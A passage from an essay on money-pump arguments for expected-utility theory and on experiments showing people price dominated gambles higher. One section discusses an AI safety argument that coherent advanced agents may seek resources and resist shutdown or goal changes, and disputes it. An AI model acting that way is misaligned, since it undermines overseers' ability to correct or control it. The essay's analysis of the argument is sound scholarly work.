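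The person could also escape by deciding at the start to decline all three offers and then doing so, which philosophers call resolute choice. But at offer 3 they can get $80 for a gamble they value at $74, so refusing means acting against their own preference. Gustafsson argues that refusing is irrational if that preference already reflects everything they care about. The plan leaves them better off than paying ten cents would have, which was a reason to adopt it at the start. That is not a reason to refuse offer 3, because the alternative by then is to have $80.

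In other versions of resolute choice, adopting the plan changes the person. If it makes them prefer G24 to $80, they escape the pump by giving up the cycle, which amounts to admitting that something was wrong with the cycle. If it makes them unable to accept later offers, they have an option that the original scheme did not include, and a trader could attach a cost to it. They might instead care about keeping to plans, or about not being a victim, for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too, because the chance to keep G24 for free is a sunk cost once they can no longer take it.

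That last reply depends on limiting what people may reasonably care about. Without a limit, a person could excuse any cycle, just as they could excuse any violation of dominance, by adding a detail to the outcome, such as "when I could have had G24". Gustafsson's rule is to treat two outcomes as different only if a rational person could prefer one of them. The rule doesn't settle whether a rational person could have a preference based on such a detail, and defenders of resolute choice think they could.

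These disagreements depend on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, on which what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options still open. Someone who evaluates whole plans will deny it. They might say that they can't be blamed for refusing $80 if refusing was part of the best plan they had. But in this case there is little worth defending, because to keep both a high price for G0 and a preference for G24, the person would have to stick to plans against their own wishes, when they could simply lower the price.

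Critics have also argued that money pumps would show even perfectly coherent people to be irrational, because infinitely many offers can trap them too. For example, a trader might pay a person a little more at every step, but require anyone who accepts every offer to return all the money and pay a penalty. Each offer seems worth taking. Gustafsson answers that a person with foresight cannot be required to take them all, since they would do better to refuse the first offer if they expected to accept every later one. But wherever they stop, they pass up a larger sum that they could have had for sure. A defender of money pumps can therefore treat paying for what one could have kept as proof of irrationality, but not missing a sure gain.

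### How much dominance does the argument assume?

So far the victim has been someone who prices G0 higher but chooses G24. A person who preferred G0 in both pricing and choice would have no cycle, but a trader could still exploit them. If one spinner settles both gambles, the trader can charge the person ten cents to swap their G24 for G0. The person is then worse off wherever the pointer stops, by ten cents in the large region and by $24.10 in the small one.

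The exploitation argument for dominance is circular. It will persuade only people who already think that being poorer in every state counts against an option, which is the principle of statewise dominance.

Gustafsson's pump for independence is a better argument because it does not assume that G24 is better than G0. The person now owns G0. If the pointer stops in the small region, where G0 pays nothing, the trader will offer them $24 for free. They would accept, since they prefer $24 to nothing. They can therefore see in advance that their G0 is in effect G24, which they like less, so they will pay the trader ten cents beforehand to cancel the offer. They end up with G0 minus ten cents when they could have kept G0 without paying. The argument assumes that $24 is better than nothing and that losing ten cents is bad. It also assumes separability, because a resolute person could plan to refuse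 the $24.

A similar scheme works against some people with Allais's pattern of preferences. Suppose someone prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. They have a ticket that gives them the 33-in-34 chance if an event with a probability of 34% occurs, so their overall chance of $2,500 is 33%. If the event occurs, a trader will offer them $2,400 for the ticket, and they will accept. Because they foresee this, they regard the ticket as a 34% chance of $2,400, which they like less than a 33% chance of $2,500, so they pay to cancel the later offer. People who find these preferences reasonable have a motive to reject separability. If they do, they can no longer use the independence pump against a person who prefers G0, and would have to rely on the rearrangement argument for dominance instead.

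To get from here to the full theory of expected utility, Gustafsson assumes a form of stochastic dominance. On this assumption, an option becomes worse if there is some chance of getting a slightly worse version of one of its outcomes instead of the outcome itself. So the objection that the argument uses dominance to prove coherence is correct for the stronger forms of independence. This need not be a problem when arguing with someone like Buchak, who also accepts dominance. But the argument for expected utility therefore can't be used as independent support for dominance.

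Dougherty uses dominance reasoning more openly, in place of backward induction. In one example, Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate, and has a pint of each. A seller will offer Jones a pint of strawberry for a pint of vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. The table shows how many pints Jones ends up with, depending on the first decision and the two later ones.

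| Chocolate deal, vanilla deal | Jones accepts the strawberry deal | Jones refuses the strawberry deal |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, accept | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| Accept, refuse | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
| Refuse, accept | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
| Refuse, refuse | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

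In every row, accepting the deal means trading a pint of vanilla and some money for a pint of strawberry, which Jones prefers. So Jones should accept the deal, whatever happens later, and the same reasoning applies to the other two deals. But if Jones accepts all three, Jones ends up with a pint of each flavour, the same as after refusing all three, and has less money.

Jones doesn't need to predict any future choice, but Dougherty has to assume that accepting one deal does not affect whether Jones accepts the others, and that Jones's preference between flavours does not depend on what else is in the freezer. The second assumption is less plausible for gambles, since how attractive a risk is may depend on what other risks a person already holds. Dougherty also admits that the argument does not apply to someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but transitive over larger collections,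 although those preferences also seem irrational.

Money pumps for cycles do not by themselves rule out other failures of transitivity. In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) considers a climber who is indifferent between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres) and Monte Rosa (4,633 metres), and between Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso (4,061 metres), but prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso. These attitudes do not form a cycle of strict preferences, but Gustafsson had proposed in 2010 to create one by spreading the three options over three events.

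| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Mont Blanc | Monte Rosa | Gran Paradiso |
| Bet 2 | Monte Rosa | Gran Paradiso | Mont Blanc |
| Bet 3 | Gran Paradiso | Mont Blanc | Monte Rosa |

By dominance, the climber should prefer bet 2 to bet 1, bet 3 to bet 2, and bet 1 to bet 3. Mongin objects that preferences may depend on the events, which here could be the climber's physical condition. All three climbs may be equally dull to a climber in excellent condition and equally horrendous to one in mediocre condition. Only a climber in fair condition then cares which mountain it is, and one preference is not enough to make a circle. This objection does not defend the combination of high prices for G0 and a choice of G24, because that combination already contains a full circle of strict preferences.

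*On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) raises a more general doubt. It formally defines invulnerability to money pumps and shows that behaviour can be invulnerable, and also meet a requirement called maximal opportunism, while satisfying none of the standard consistency conditions. Deriving an ordering of the options and the sure-thing principle requires two further conditions. Avoiding money pumps is therefore not enough to make a person coherent. This is compatible with Gustafsson's arguments, which also rely on more than the wish to avoid losses, but it means that the case for coherence depends on the extra principles, above all separability.

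### Is there a coherence theorem?

Some writers on AI safety use these arguments to predict how advanced artificial agents will behave. The post *Money pumping* sums up the underlying idea: you are vulnerable only to the extent that you depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and other decision theories are "bad for your wealth". Others speak of "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Advanced agents will presumably avoid dominated strategies, so, the argument goes, they will maximise expected utility, and may well seek resources and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

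But none of the theorems usually cited establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Leonard Savage's theorem are about when a utility function can represent preferences, not about losing money, though Savage's also derives the agent's probabilities. Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not their preferences over outcomes. The complete class theorem in statistics comes closest, since it connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

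Money-pump arguments link incoherence with loss, but they are not theorems, because they rest on premises that one can reasonably deny. Completeness is the easiest to deny. Suppose that someone regards no amount between $70 and $85 as clearly better or worse than G24. They may exchange $76 for G24, and then exchange G24 for $75. They have lost a dollar without acting against a preference in either trade, but their preferences did not force them to make either one.

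They can protect themselves with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. For example, if they have given up $76, they will not accept $75. If their strict preferences are transitive and they know the offers in advance, they can always follow this policy without acting against a preference, and it protects them from every pump of this type.

Gustafsson considers a similar rule, on which a person keeps to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. He replies that it is hard to see what would be irrational about abandoning the plan without such a preference. When the person chooses between G24 and $75, the $76 is no longer available, and they have no preference between the two remaining options. If this is right, rationality permits following the rule but does not require it, and a person with incomplete preferences might still lose the dollar without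 making a mistake at any step.

That reply may successfully defend completeness as a norm, but it does little to support the prediction about machines. Predicting that advanced agents will have complete preferences requires a reason to think they will not follow the policy, which is safe and easy to state and takes little effort to follow. After giving up $76, an agent with the policy treats G24 as though it were better than $75, so a defender of the prediction could say that it starts to look like an agent with complete preferences. But the same agent might accept $75 for G24 if nobody had ever offered it $76, and no single ranking of the options describes both choices.

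The critics are right that no coherence theorem exists and that the threat of exploitation gives little reason to expect complete preferences. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the stronger forms of independence assume completeness, but the argument against cycles and the independence pump against preferring G0 to G24 do not, so the critics would go too far if they rejected every argument from exploitation. The protective policy does not help a person with cyclic preferences, because it works only when strict preferences are transitive. Predicting that artificial agents will maximise expected utility would still require other evidence, for example about what training rewards.

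### What happened when people lost real money

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview in which Lichtenstein talks a student through a money pump. The student preferred a bet with a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points to one with an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600, but had priced the long shot at 550 points and the likely win at 400. Lichtenstein sold him the long shot for 550 points, exchanged it for the likely win, and bought that back for 401. The student noticed at once that he was losing, and after one round he was down 149 points. He agreed that his answers were inconsistent but was reluctant to change any of them.

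Economists later put larger groups through similar trades for money. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews a 1985 experiment by Joyce Berg and colleagues, in which people chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all the bets, then repeated both tasks. Between the two runs, the experimenters ran each subject in some groups through a money pump once for each pair on which the subject's prices and choice disagreed. They had not announced this, but had told subjects that they might carry out any trades consistent with the subjects' answers.

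| | Disagreements per person, first run | Second run | Average size, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Subjects who were money-pumped started with more disagreements than the others but ended with about the same number. The gap between conflicting prices shrank in both groups, so some of the improvement came from practice alone.

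Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made the lesson much more obvious by pumping people immediately and repeating the same pair of bets until the inconsistency was gone. Of 83 people, 29 priced and chose inconsistently on the first pair, and those 29 needed an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. On the second pair 16 people were inconsistent, and on the third 7 were.

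The third pair is the best test of whether the pump made the difference. By then 40 people had been through it at least once, and one of them was inconsistent, compared with 6 of the 43 who had never lost money this way. So people did carry the lesson over to new bets. It is less clear what they learned, because nobody in this experiment played the bets. As Braga points out, their earnings depended only on whether their prices and choices agreed, not on how they felt about the bets.

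Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality Spillovers*, found that the effect spreads to other tasks. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, people who had lost money in one set of tasks also became more consistent in hypothetical ones, including lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. They mainly lowered their prices for the long shots rather than changing their choices. In a 2007 follow-up, Cherry and Shogren produced the same effects by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking anyone's money, so losing money is not essential and understanding the problem may be enough. Unlike with G24 and G0, though, neither bet in these experiments dominated the other, so becoming consistent did not mean correcting a known mistake.

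Ordinary markets are less effective at correcting inconsistencies, because few people outside confidence tricks meet a trader who exploits theirs within minutes. In an experiment by James Cox and David Grether in 1996, people sold bets in repeated auctions where the lowest bidder sold at the second-lowest price. Among those who had chosen the bet with the likely win, the share who priced the long shot higher fell from 75% to 28% over five rounds. But the opposite inconsistency rose from 8% to 33% among those who had chosen the long shot. Loomes and colleagues suspect that people were partly moving their bids towards earlier market prices, which in such an auction are lower than most people's own.

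To reduce this problem, Loomes and colleagues set prices at the median bid and had 175 people both buy and sell over six rounds.

| Number of people whose price and choice disagreed | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling: chose the likely win, priced the long shot higher | 49 | 42 |
| Selling: chose the long shot, priced the likely win higher | 10 | 19 |
| Buying: chose the likely win, priced the long shot higher | 39 | 41 |
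| Buying: chose the long shot, priced the likely win higher | 10 | 12 |

The total number of inconsistencies rose slightly in both markets, but the average gap between a person's selling and buying prices for the long shot fell from £1.46 to £0.53. This gap can protect people from a pump, although the protection depends on which two prices the trader uses. To exploit someone who prefers the likely win, a trader must buy it from them and sell them the long shot. The average buying price for the long shot was £0.44 above the average selling price for the likely win in the first round and £0.46 above it in the last, so the typical person was about as easy to pump after six rounds of trading as before.

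## People who price the worse gamble higher

The bets in those trading experiments differed in their odds as well as their prizes, so a person could reasonably have priced either one higher. G24 and G0 differ only in what a person gets 5% of the time. Birnbaum and colleagues had 53 psychology students price 63 gambles, including these two, three times, once as a buyer's adviser, once as a seller's adviser and once as a neutral judge. The students read a warning that the buyer would be upset with an adviser who let them pay too much, and the seller with one who let them sell for too little.

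| Point of view | Priced G0 higher | Priced G24 higher | Same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| Neutral judge | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Seller | 36% | 36% | 28% |

As sellers' advisers the students split evenly, but their average price was still higher for G0 than for G24.

When $96 was unlikely, students on average put a higher price on a gamble that otherwise paid $24 than on one that otherwise paid nothing, as dominance requires. The order reversed when the chance of $96 reached .8, and stayed reversed at .9 and .95, from all three points of view. If each of these nine comparisons were a coin flip, all nine would violate dominance once in 512 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the same 53 people produced all nine results.

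### Stakes, losses and payment

Mellers and colleagues ran five more experiments to find out when the violations occur. They drew each gamble as a spinner with a black and a grey region and did not print the probabilities, which makes calculation harder. Subjects imagined they owned each gamble. They stated the least they would accept to sell it or, if they would rather not play, the most they would pay to avoid it.

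| Better gamble | Worse gamble | People | Violated dominance | Respected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ($83.50, .95; $31.50) | ($83.50, .95; $0) | 58 | 54% | 28% |
| ($960, .95; $240) | ($960, .95; $0) | 37 | 54% | 32% |
| (−$83.50, .95; $0) | (−$83.50, .95; −$31.50) | 71 | 42% | 32% |
| (−$960, .95; $0) | (−$960, .95; −$240) | 37 | 49% | 27% |

With losses, people violate stochastic dominance when they would pay more to avoid the better gamble. Many people would pay more to avoid a 95% chance of losing $83.50 than to avoid the same chance plus a 5% chance of losing $31.50. In the $960 gambles, the 5% chance of $240 adds $12 to the expected value, but people priced the gamble without it $44.20 higher on average.

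The size of the stakes seems to make little difference. In *Dominance Violations in Judged Prices of Two- and Three-outcome Gambles*, Mellers, Berretty and Birnbaum (1995) had 163 students price gambles. The share who priced the worse gamble higher fell from 55% to 48% to 45% as the top prize rose from $96 to $480 to $960. Mellers and her colleagues report that another group, led by the decision analyst Detlof von Winterfeldt, used the same gambles and procedure and found that the share rose with the top prize, from 35% to 42% to 51%.

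All of these sums were imaginary. In one of the 1992 experiments, Mellers and colleagues paid 39 people $5 each and told them that two gambles would be drawn at random and they would also play the one they had priced higher. 36% of them violated dominance, compared with 45% of unpaid people who priced the same pair, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only one of the paid subjects defended the violation afterwards.

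This is weaker evidence than it seems that money makes no difference. With 39 people, only a large effect would have been detectable. There were also 112 gambles, which make 6,216 possible pairs, so a subject who believed the draw was random had almost no reason to worry about any particular pair. (In fact the experimenters always drew the two gambles in the first row of the table.)

In 1995, Mellers and colleagues tried payment again, using gambles with three prizes. In one pair, both gambles offered a 47.5% chance of $96 and a 47.5% chance of $90, and the remaining 5% chance paid $20 in one gamble and nothing in the other. In the four pairs with similar top prizes where the lowest prize had a probability of .10 or less, between 39% and 51% of unpaid subjects violated dominance, and no more than 26% respected it. Among paid subjects, 34% to 45% violated dominance, and in three of the four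 pairs more people respected it than violated it. Average prices did not differ significantly between the paid and unpaid groups. But the experimenters paid only 3% of the stated prizes, so giving up a 5% chance of $20 cost a subject 3 cents on average. These experiments show that people still make the mistake when a little money is at stake, but not how many would make it if it cost them a lot.

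### How easily people can compare the gambles

Someone who prices over a hundred gambles will probably not remember what they said about G24 when they reach G0. In the last of the 1992 experiments, Mellers and colleagues gave 304 people only 20 gambles, with G24 and G0 on separate pages. 31% priced G0 higher and 45% priced G24 higher. The experimenters call the 31% a significant reduction from an experiment that used 152 gambles, but their test statistic gives a *p*-value of about .056, just above the usual cut-off. The short version took 15 minutes instead of an hour and a half, so its subjects may simply have been less tired.

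In *Scale convergence and utility measurement* (1992), Michael Birnbaum and Sara Sutton reported that only 5 of 72 people chose G0 over G24 in a direct choice. The same 72 people priced both gambles, and their prices showed the usual violations of dominance. The pricing violation therefore can't be due to a lasting failure to see that $24 is better than nothing.

Poor skill at naming prices can't be the whole cause either, since the violation also appeared when Birnbaum had 46 students choose between gambles and lists of sure sums. He took the smallest sum that a student preferred to a gamble as the gamble's value for that student. He told them to prefer a gamble to any sum below its lowest prize. This kept them from valuing G24 at less than $24 but put no such limit on G0, so it should have made violations less likely. Each student saw every gamble twice, once with a list of mostly small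 sums and once with a list of mostly large ones.

| Chance of $96 | Sums on the list | Average value if it otherwise pays $0 | If it otherwise pays $24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .80 | Mostly small | $74.00 | $69.40 |
| .80 | Mostly large | $78.20 | $74.30 |
| .95 | Mostly small | $79.20 | $77.30 |
| .95 | Mostly large | $82.80 | $79.40 |

Over these four comparisons, 70% of the students violated dominance at least once, but one careless answer is enough for that. A better measure is whether a student violated dominance more often than they respected it. Half of them did, and a quarter did the reverse.

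Students also valued 29 of the 30 gambles higher, on average, when the list contained mostly large sums. For example, a 5% chance of $48 has an expected value of $2.40, but students found it as good as $14.61 with one list and $26.67 with the other. If people had come to the experiment with a fixed value for each gamble, the list should not have mattered. They seem to have worked out a value on the spot, partly from the sums on the list.

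In *Violations of Monotonicity in Choices between Gambles and Certain Cash*, Birnbaum and Thompson (1996) repeated the experiment with 80 students and a single list of evenly spaced sums. For the same two pairs of gambles, 47 students violated dominance at least once and only 11 respected it both times. The rest valued the gambles equally in at least one pair. Raising the lowest prize from nothing to $48 also made the gamble less popular. When the alternative was a sure $80, 41% of students chose the money over G0, 48% chose it over G24, and 52% chose it over a gamble that paid $96 with the same probability and $48 otherwise.

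But this held only for sums larger than the lowest prize. Offered a choice between a sure $40 and an 80% chance of $96, 19% of people took the money if the gamble otherwise paid nothing, and 1% if it otherwise paid $48. At $70 the figures were 42% and 54%. No single ranking of the two gambles fits both results. When the money was less than the gamble was certain to pay, nearly everyone saw which was better, as the instructions had told them to. At higher sums there was no such obvious comparison.

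A different way of eliciting choices, the staircase procedure, produced fewer violations. It offers one sum at a time and raises or lowers the next offer according to the answer, until it closes in on the person's certainty equivalent. In *Tests of Consequence Monotonicity in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, von Winterfeldt, Chung and colleagues (1997) compared two choice procedures with judged prices. They found slightly fewer violations with one of the choice procedures and fewer overall than in earlier studies, and concluded that most of the remaining ones were noise. Birnbaum and Thompson object that the staircase offers larger sums for gambles with higher expected values. Because people's valuations move towards the sums they see, the procedure could raise the better gamble's value by itself. But this effect should be small for G24 and G0, because their expected values differ by only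 $1.20.

Birnbaum and Thompson conclude that whether people respect dominance depends on how easily they can see it, not on whether they choose or name a price. This fits the results well, since even a choice between G0 and $80 doesn't prompt people to think of G24.

### Weights that depend on the prize

This explains why people fail to notice the violation, but not why they favour G0, since people who forgot their earlier prices could just as easily have erred in favour of G24. Birnbaum's explanation is configural-weight theory, which he had developed in the 1970s to describe how people combine pieces of information, for example when judging someone's character or the value of a used car. According to the theory, a person values a gamble at a weighted average of its prizes, where the weight of each prize depends on its probability and on how it compares with the other prizes. To account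 for the pricing violations, Birnbaum and colleagues added the assumption that the lowest prize gets less weight when it is zero than when it is positive.

Let *h* be the weight on $24 in G24 and *z* the weight on zero in G0. The weights in each gamble add up to 1. If utility is linear, so that each extra dollar is worth the same, the prices are

price of G24 = 96(1 − *h*) + 24*h* = 96 − 72*h*

price of G0 = 96(1 − *z*) + 0*z* = 96 − 96*z*

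G0 gets the higher price exactly when 96*z* is less than 72*h*, or

*h*/*z* > 96/72 = 4/3

Moving all the weight from $96 to zero would lower the price by $96, while moving it to $24 would lower the price by only $72. G24 therefore gets the lower price only if the weight on $24, *h*, is more than a third larger than the weight on zero, *z*. In rank-dependent theories such as Quiggin's, *h* and *z* are equal, so G24 always has the higher price.

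Birnbaum and colleagues estimated the weights from their subjects' average prices. For sellers, *h* was .33 and *z* was .18, a ratio of about 1.8. The predicted prices are then

G24: 96 − 72 × .33 = about $72

G0: 96 − 96 × .18 = about $79

Both weights are much larger than the actual probability of .05, so the theory underweights zero only in comparison with other low prizes. Mellers and colleagues describe gambles with a zero as overpriced, which is true relative to the other gambles. But both predicted prices are below the gambles' expected values, which are $91.20 for G0 and $92.40 for G24, and the price of G24 is further below. Why a 5% chance of $24 puts people off needs explaining as much as why they ignore a 5% chance of nothing.

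The figure of 4/3 depends on linear utility. In general, *h*/*z* must exceed

[*u*($96) − *u*($0)] / [*u*($96) − *u*($24)]

If utility were the square root of the dollar amount, this would be 2, and weights of .33 and .18 would no longer produce a violation. But when Birnbaum and colleagues let the utilities vary instead of assuming that utility was linear, the estimates were within $2 of the dollar amounts, except that $0 had an estimated value of $2.89.

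The theory also explains why the violation appears only when the top prize is likely. Mellers and colleagues approximate the sellers' weights with two straight lines, where *q* is the probability of the lowest prize:

*h* = .59*q* + .29

*z* = .74*q* + .14

| Chance of $96 | *h* | *z* | *h*/*z* | Predicted price if it otherwise pays $24 | If it otherwise pays $0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | .32 | .18 | 1.81 | $73 | $79 |
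| .80 | .41 | .29 | 1.42 | $67 | $68 |
| .50 | .59 | .51 | 1.15 | $54 | $47 |
| .05 | .85 | .84 | 1.01 | $35 | $15 |

The ratio passes 4/3 when the chance of $96 is about .74, close to where the average prices crossed in the experiments. Two simple lines are therefore enough to reproduce the pattern, but the agreement is not independent evidence because the weights come from the same prices.

For buyers, the theory puts more weight on the lower prize because it assumes they worry more about paying too much than about missing a bargain. This lowers the predicted prices to about $57 for G24 and $62 for G0. The gap between them is nearly as wide as for sellers, so the theory does not explain why 53% of the students violated dominance as buyers and only 36% did as sellers. It describes average prices and explains little about how individuals differ.

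### Tests of the theory

A better test is to apply the old weights to new gambles. Mellers and colleagues did this in 1995 with three-prize gambles. The theory predicted that the worse gamble would have the higher average price in 12 of 18 pairs. In the unpaid group, this happened in 9 of those 12 pairs and in 1 of the other 6. In the pair with the unpredicted violation, both gambles had an 85% chance of winning $96 and a 10% chance of losing $10. The remaining 5% chance paid nothing in one gamble and $20 in the other, and 53% of people put a higher price on the one that paid nothing.

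Another result from the same study is harder to reconcile with the theory. The 163 students also priced a gamble that paid $96 with probability .95 and otherwise $6. According to the theory, $6 should get the same weight as $24 because it is not zero, so this gamble should be worth about $6 less than G24. But 48% of the students priced it above G24, almost as many as the 55% who priced G0 above G24. Zero has some special effect, because 14% of students violated dominance only in the comparison with zero, while 7% did so only in the comparison with $6. But most of the violations came from the 41% who priced both gambles above G24. Either their prices were very imprecise, or something makes people neglect small prizes in general.

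### Why would zero count for less?

One suggestion is that people price gambles by roughly calculating their expected value. For G0, they can multiply $96 by .95 and ignore the zero. For G24, they have to include the $24 and take an average. People who price gambles this way may leave zero out of the calculation and so give it too little weight.

The narrowest version of this suggestion is that people use a multiplication shortcut for two-prize gambles when one prize is zero, and average the prizes in all other gambles. The three-prize experiments count against this, because a gamble that pays $96, $90 or nothing can't be priced with one multiplication, yet people still overvalue it. The experiments don't rule out a looser version, in which people drop the zero from any gamble and combine the remaining prizes.

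Mellers and colleagues also suggest that people simplify G24 by first imagining an even chance of $96 and $24, then adjusting for the real odds. The even gamble has an expected value of $60, and averaging this with the $91.20 that G0 is worth would give a price of $75.60 for G24. A person who found G0 simple enough to price directly would skip this step and price G0 higher. This explains why the $24 lowers the price so much, but it assumes that a zero makes the step unnecessary, which nobody has tested directly.

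A broader explanation is that people treat a small prize as mildly good news and average it with the better news, when they should add it. In a 1983 experiment, Birnbaum and Mellers asked people how likely a hypothesis was. People who knew only that such hypotheses were usually true rated it more likely than people who also had a confirming report from a weak but informative source, although the report should have made them more confident. If $24 works in the same way, people average it with the larger prize, but have little to average when the smaller prize is zero. Birnbaum concludes that a savings company selling low-risk investments should not advertise that customers will get back 25% of their money in the unlikely event of bankruptcy, because the promise could make the investment seem worse.

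These explanations are compatible, and the pricing data alone can't tell them apart. The comparison with faint praise has the advantage of covering the $6 gamble too, if people sometimes treat a very small prize as nothing.

### Do the prizes themselves change in value?

In a rival theory, the utilities change and the weights stay the same. Winning $83.50 might seem more exciting when the alternative is nothing than when it is $31.50. If the added excitement is great enough, replacing $31.50 with nothing could raise the value of the whole gamble.

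On this theory, $83.50 should seem even better when the other outcome is a loss instead of nothing. Mellers and colleagues therefore used prices from 129 people to compare a gamble offering a 95% chance of $83.50, and otherwise nothing, to gambles with the same top prize but a range of other outcomes.

| Outcome compared with $0 | Priced the worse gamble higher | Priced the better gamble higher |
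|---|---|---|
| $31.50 | 45% | 33% |
| $9.70 | 45% | 31% |
| $5.40 | 47% | 26% |
| −$5.40 | 20% | 61% |
| −$9.70 | 17% | 63% |
| −$31.50 | 13% | 73% |

Going from $5.40 to nothing and going from nothing to a loss of $5.40 are steps of the same size, but the violation rate is 47% for the first and 20% for the second. A defender of changing utilities could reply that losses hurt more than gains please, so the pain of a possible loss cancels out the contrast. This explanation is harder to apply to gambles that have only gains. Their average prices generally rose as the lower prize rose from $5.40, but prices were higher with a lower prize of zero than with one of $5.40 at all seven probabilities from .05 to .95. A contrast effect should have changed prices gradually over the whole range, not just at zero.

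Birnbaum and colleagues tested a model with a different kind of changing utility, in which buyers, sellers and neutral judges value money differently. Even with 88 adjustable numbers, this model had nearly three times the error of a configural-weight model with about a quarter as many. It also could not produce the violation of dominance, because from any one point of view a better prize always raises the price. The theory of changing weights is better supported, but its success doesn't show what people are thinking when they set a price.

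### A later replication

*Empirical evaluation of four models of buying and selling prices of gambles* (Birnbaum, Yeary and colleagues, 2016) reported buying and selling prices from another 66 students. When the chance of $100 was .10 or less, 57 of them gave higher total prices to gambles that otherwise paid $6 than to gambles that otherwise paid nothing. When the chance was .90 or more, 40 gave lower total prices to the gambles with $6, and 24 gave higher ones.

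The students also priced pairs of gambles in which every prize was positive, such as these two:

| | Prizes and probabilities | Average buying price | Average selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | $96 (.90), $14 (.05), $12 (.05) | $35 | $65 |
| Worse | $96 (.85), $90 (.05), $12 (.10) | $54 | $71 |

The better gamble gives a higher chance of winning $96, the same chance of winning at least $90, and a higher chance of winning at least $14, so it stochastically dominates the other. Over four such pairs, 51 of the 66 students (77%) priced the dominated gambles higher on average. A low weight on zero can't be the reason, since zero is not a possible outcome. The configural-weight model that fitted best in this study gives each listed prize its own share of the weight. The better gamble lists one good prize and two bad ones, while the worse gamble lists two good prizes and one bad one, so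 the model puts more weight on the bad prizes in the better gamble.

That model had five adjustable numbers and a typical error of $2.89 for the two-prize gambles. A recent version of prospect theory had nine adjustable numbers and an error of $12.67, and it cannot predict any violation of dominance in these prices. Birnbaum was testing his own theory, and one of its five numbers lets it treat zero differently. But he and his colleagues fitted the model without the three-prize gambles, and it still predicted buying prices of $32 and $50 for the pair in the table, close to the actual $35 and $54. It was less accurate for selling prices, predicting $71 and $72 when the students asked for $65 and $71.

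## Prices compared between different people

Configural-weight theory can explain why a person prices G0 above G24, but not why anyone would pay less for a gamble than for its worst prize, because a weighted average of two values always lies between them. Gneezy, List and Wu (2006) reported this behaviour in *The uncertainty effect*. They asked one group how much they would pay for a $50 bookshop gift certificate, and another how much they would pay for a lottery ticket that was sure to win either a $50 or a $100 certificate, with equal chances. On average, people would pay $26.10 for the certificate and $16.12 for the lottery ticket.

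The lottery statewise dominates the $50 certificate, since every outcome of the draw is a certificate worth at least $50. Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues (2009), in *How certain is the uncertainty effect?*, note that Gneezy and colleagues found the same result with payments due in a year, sports cards and amounts of work. It also appeared with real money, although the experimenters carried out the decisions of only 5% of those subjects. At a card show that Priceonomics describes, collectors made sealed bids for a good Ken Griffey baseball card, a lesser one, or a lottery between the two, and they bid least for the lottery. In a version that asked for choices instead of prices, more people took $25 in cash over the lottery than over the $50 certificate.

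With hypothetical gift certificates, the effect appeared when the odds were 50–50 or 60–40, but not when they were more unequal.

Gneezy and colleagues suggested that people who see only the lottery start from its average face value, $75, and subtract something for the risk. They do this without considering what they would pay for a $50 certificate, so, on this account, they can subtract too much.

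### A distaste for risk, or a misunderstanding?

Simonsohn (2008), in *Direct-Risk-Aversion*, argued that people dislike uncertainty itself, which amounts to an extra penalty for not knowing which prize one will get. In expected utility theory, a cautious person avoids a gamble because of what its prizes are worth to them, so the gamble can never be worth less than its worst prize. In the original study, the average price of a $100 certificate was $45, and the midpoint between the average prices of the two certificates was about $35.50. The penalty would have to be large, more than $19, to bring that down to $16.12.

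Simonsohn also tested whether the $50 certificate looks worse to people who know about the $100 one. He told the people pricing certificates about both, and the effect remained. On average, people valued the lotteries at 66% of their worst prize.

A simpler possibility is that people misread the offer. Someone told that they have a 50% chance of a $50 certificate and a 50% chance of a $100 one might imagine two separate draws, which would leave a one-in-four chance of winning nothing and make a low price sensible. Gideon Keren and Martijn Willemsen tested people's understanding in a study that Rydval and colleagues summarise. Only 29% to 43% of people understood the lottery when the description was purely verbal, compared with 69% to 87% when it mentioned a coin flip or a spinner. The effect seemed to occur only among those who failed the test.

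Moon (2015), in *Paying for What You'll Like?*, recounts Simonsohn's two objections to the test. It asked whether a person was "100% certain" to win at least 50 euros in book certificates, which Simonsohn thought confusing. Also, only people in the lottery group could be excluded for failing it. If those who fail such tests tend to name low prices for everything, excluding them from one group raises that group's average and hides the effect. When Simonsohn used a multiple-choice question instead, 92% of subjects correctly identified the lowest prize and nobody thought it was zero. But as Rydval and colleagues point out, nobody in that experiment priced the $50 certificate alone, so it shows that people understood the lottery but not that those same people undervalued it.

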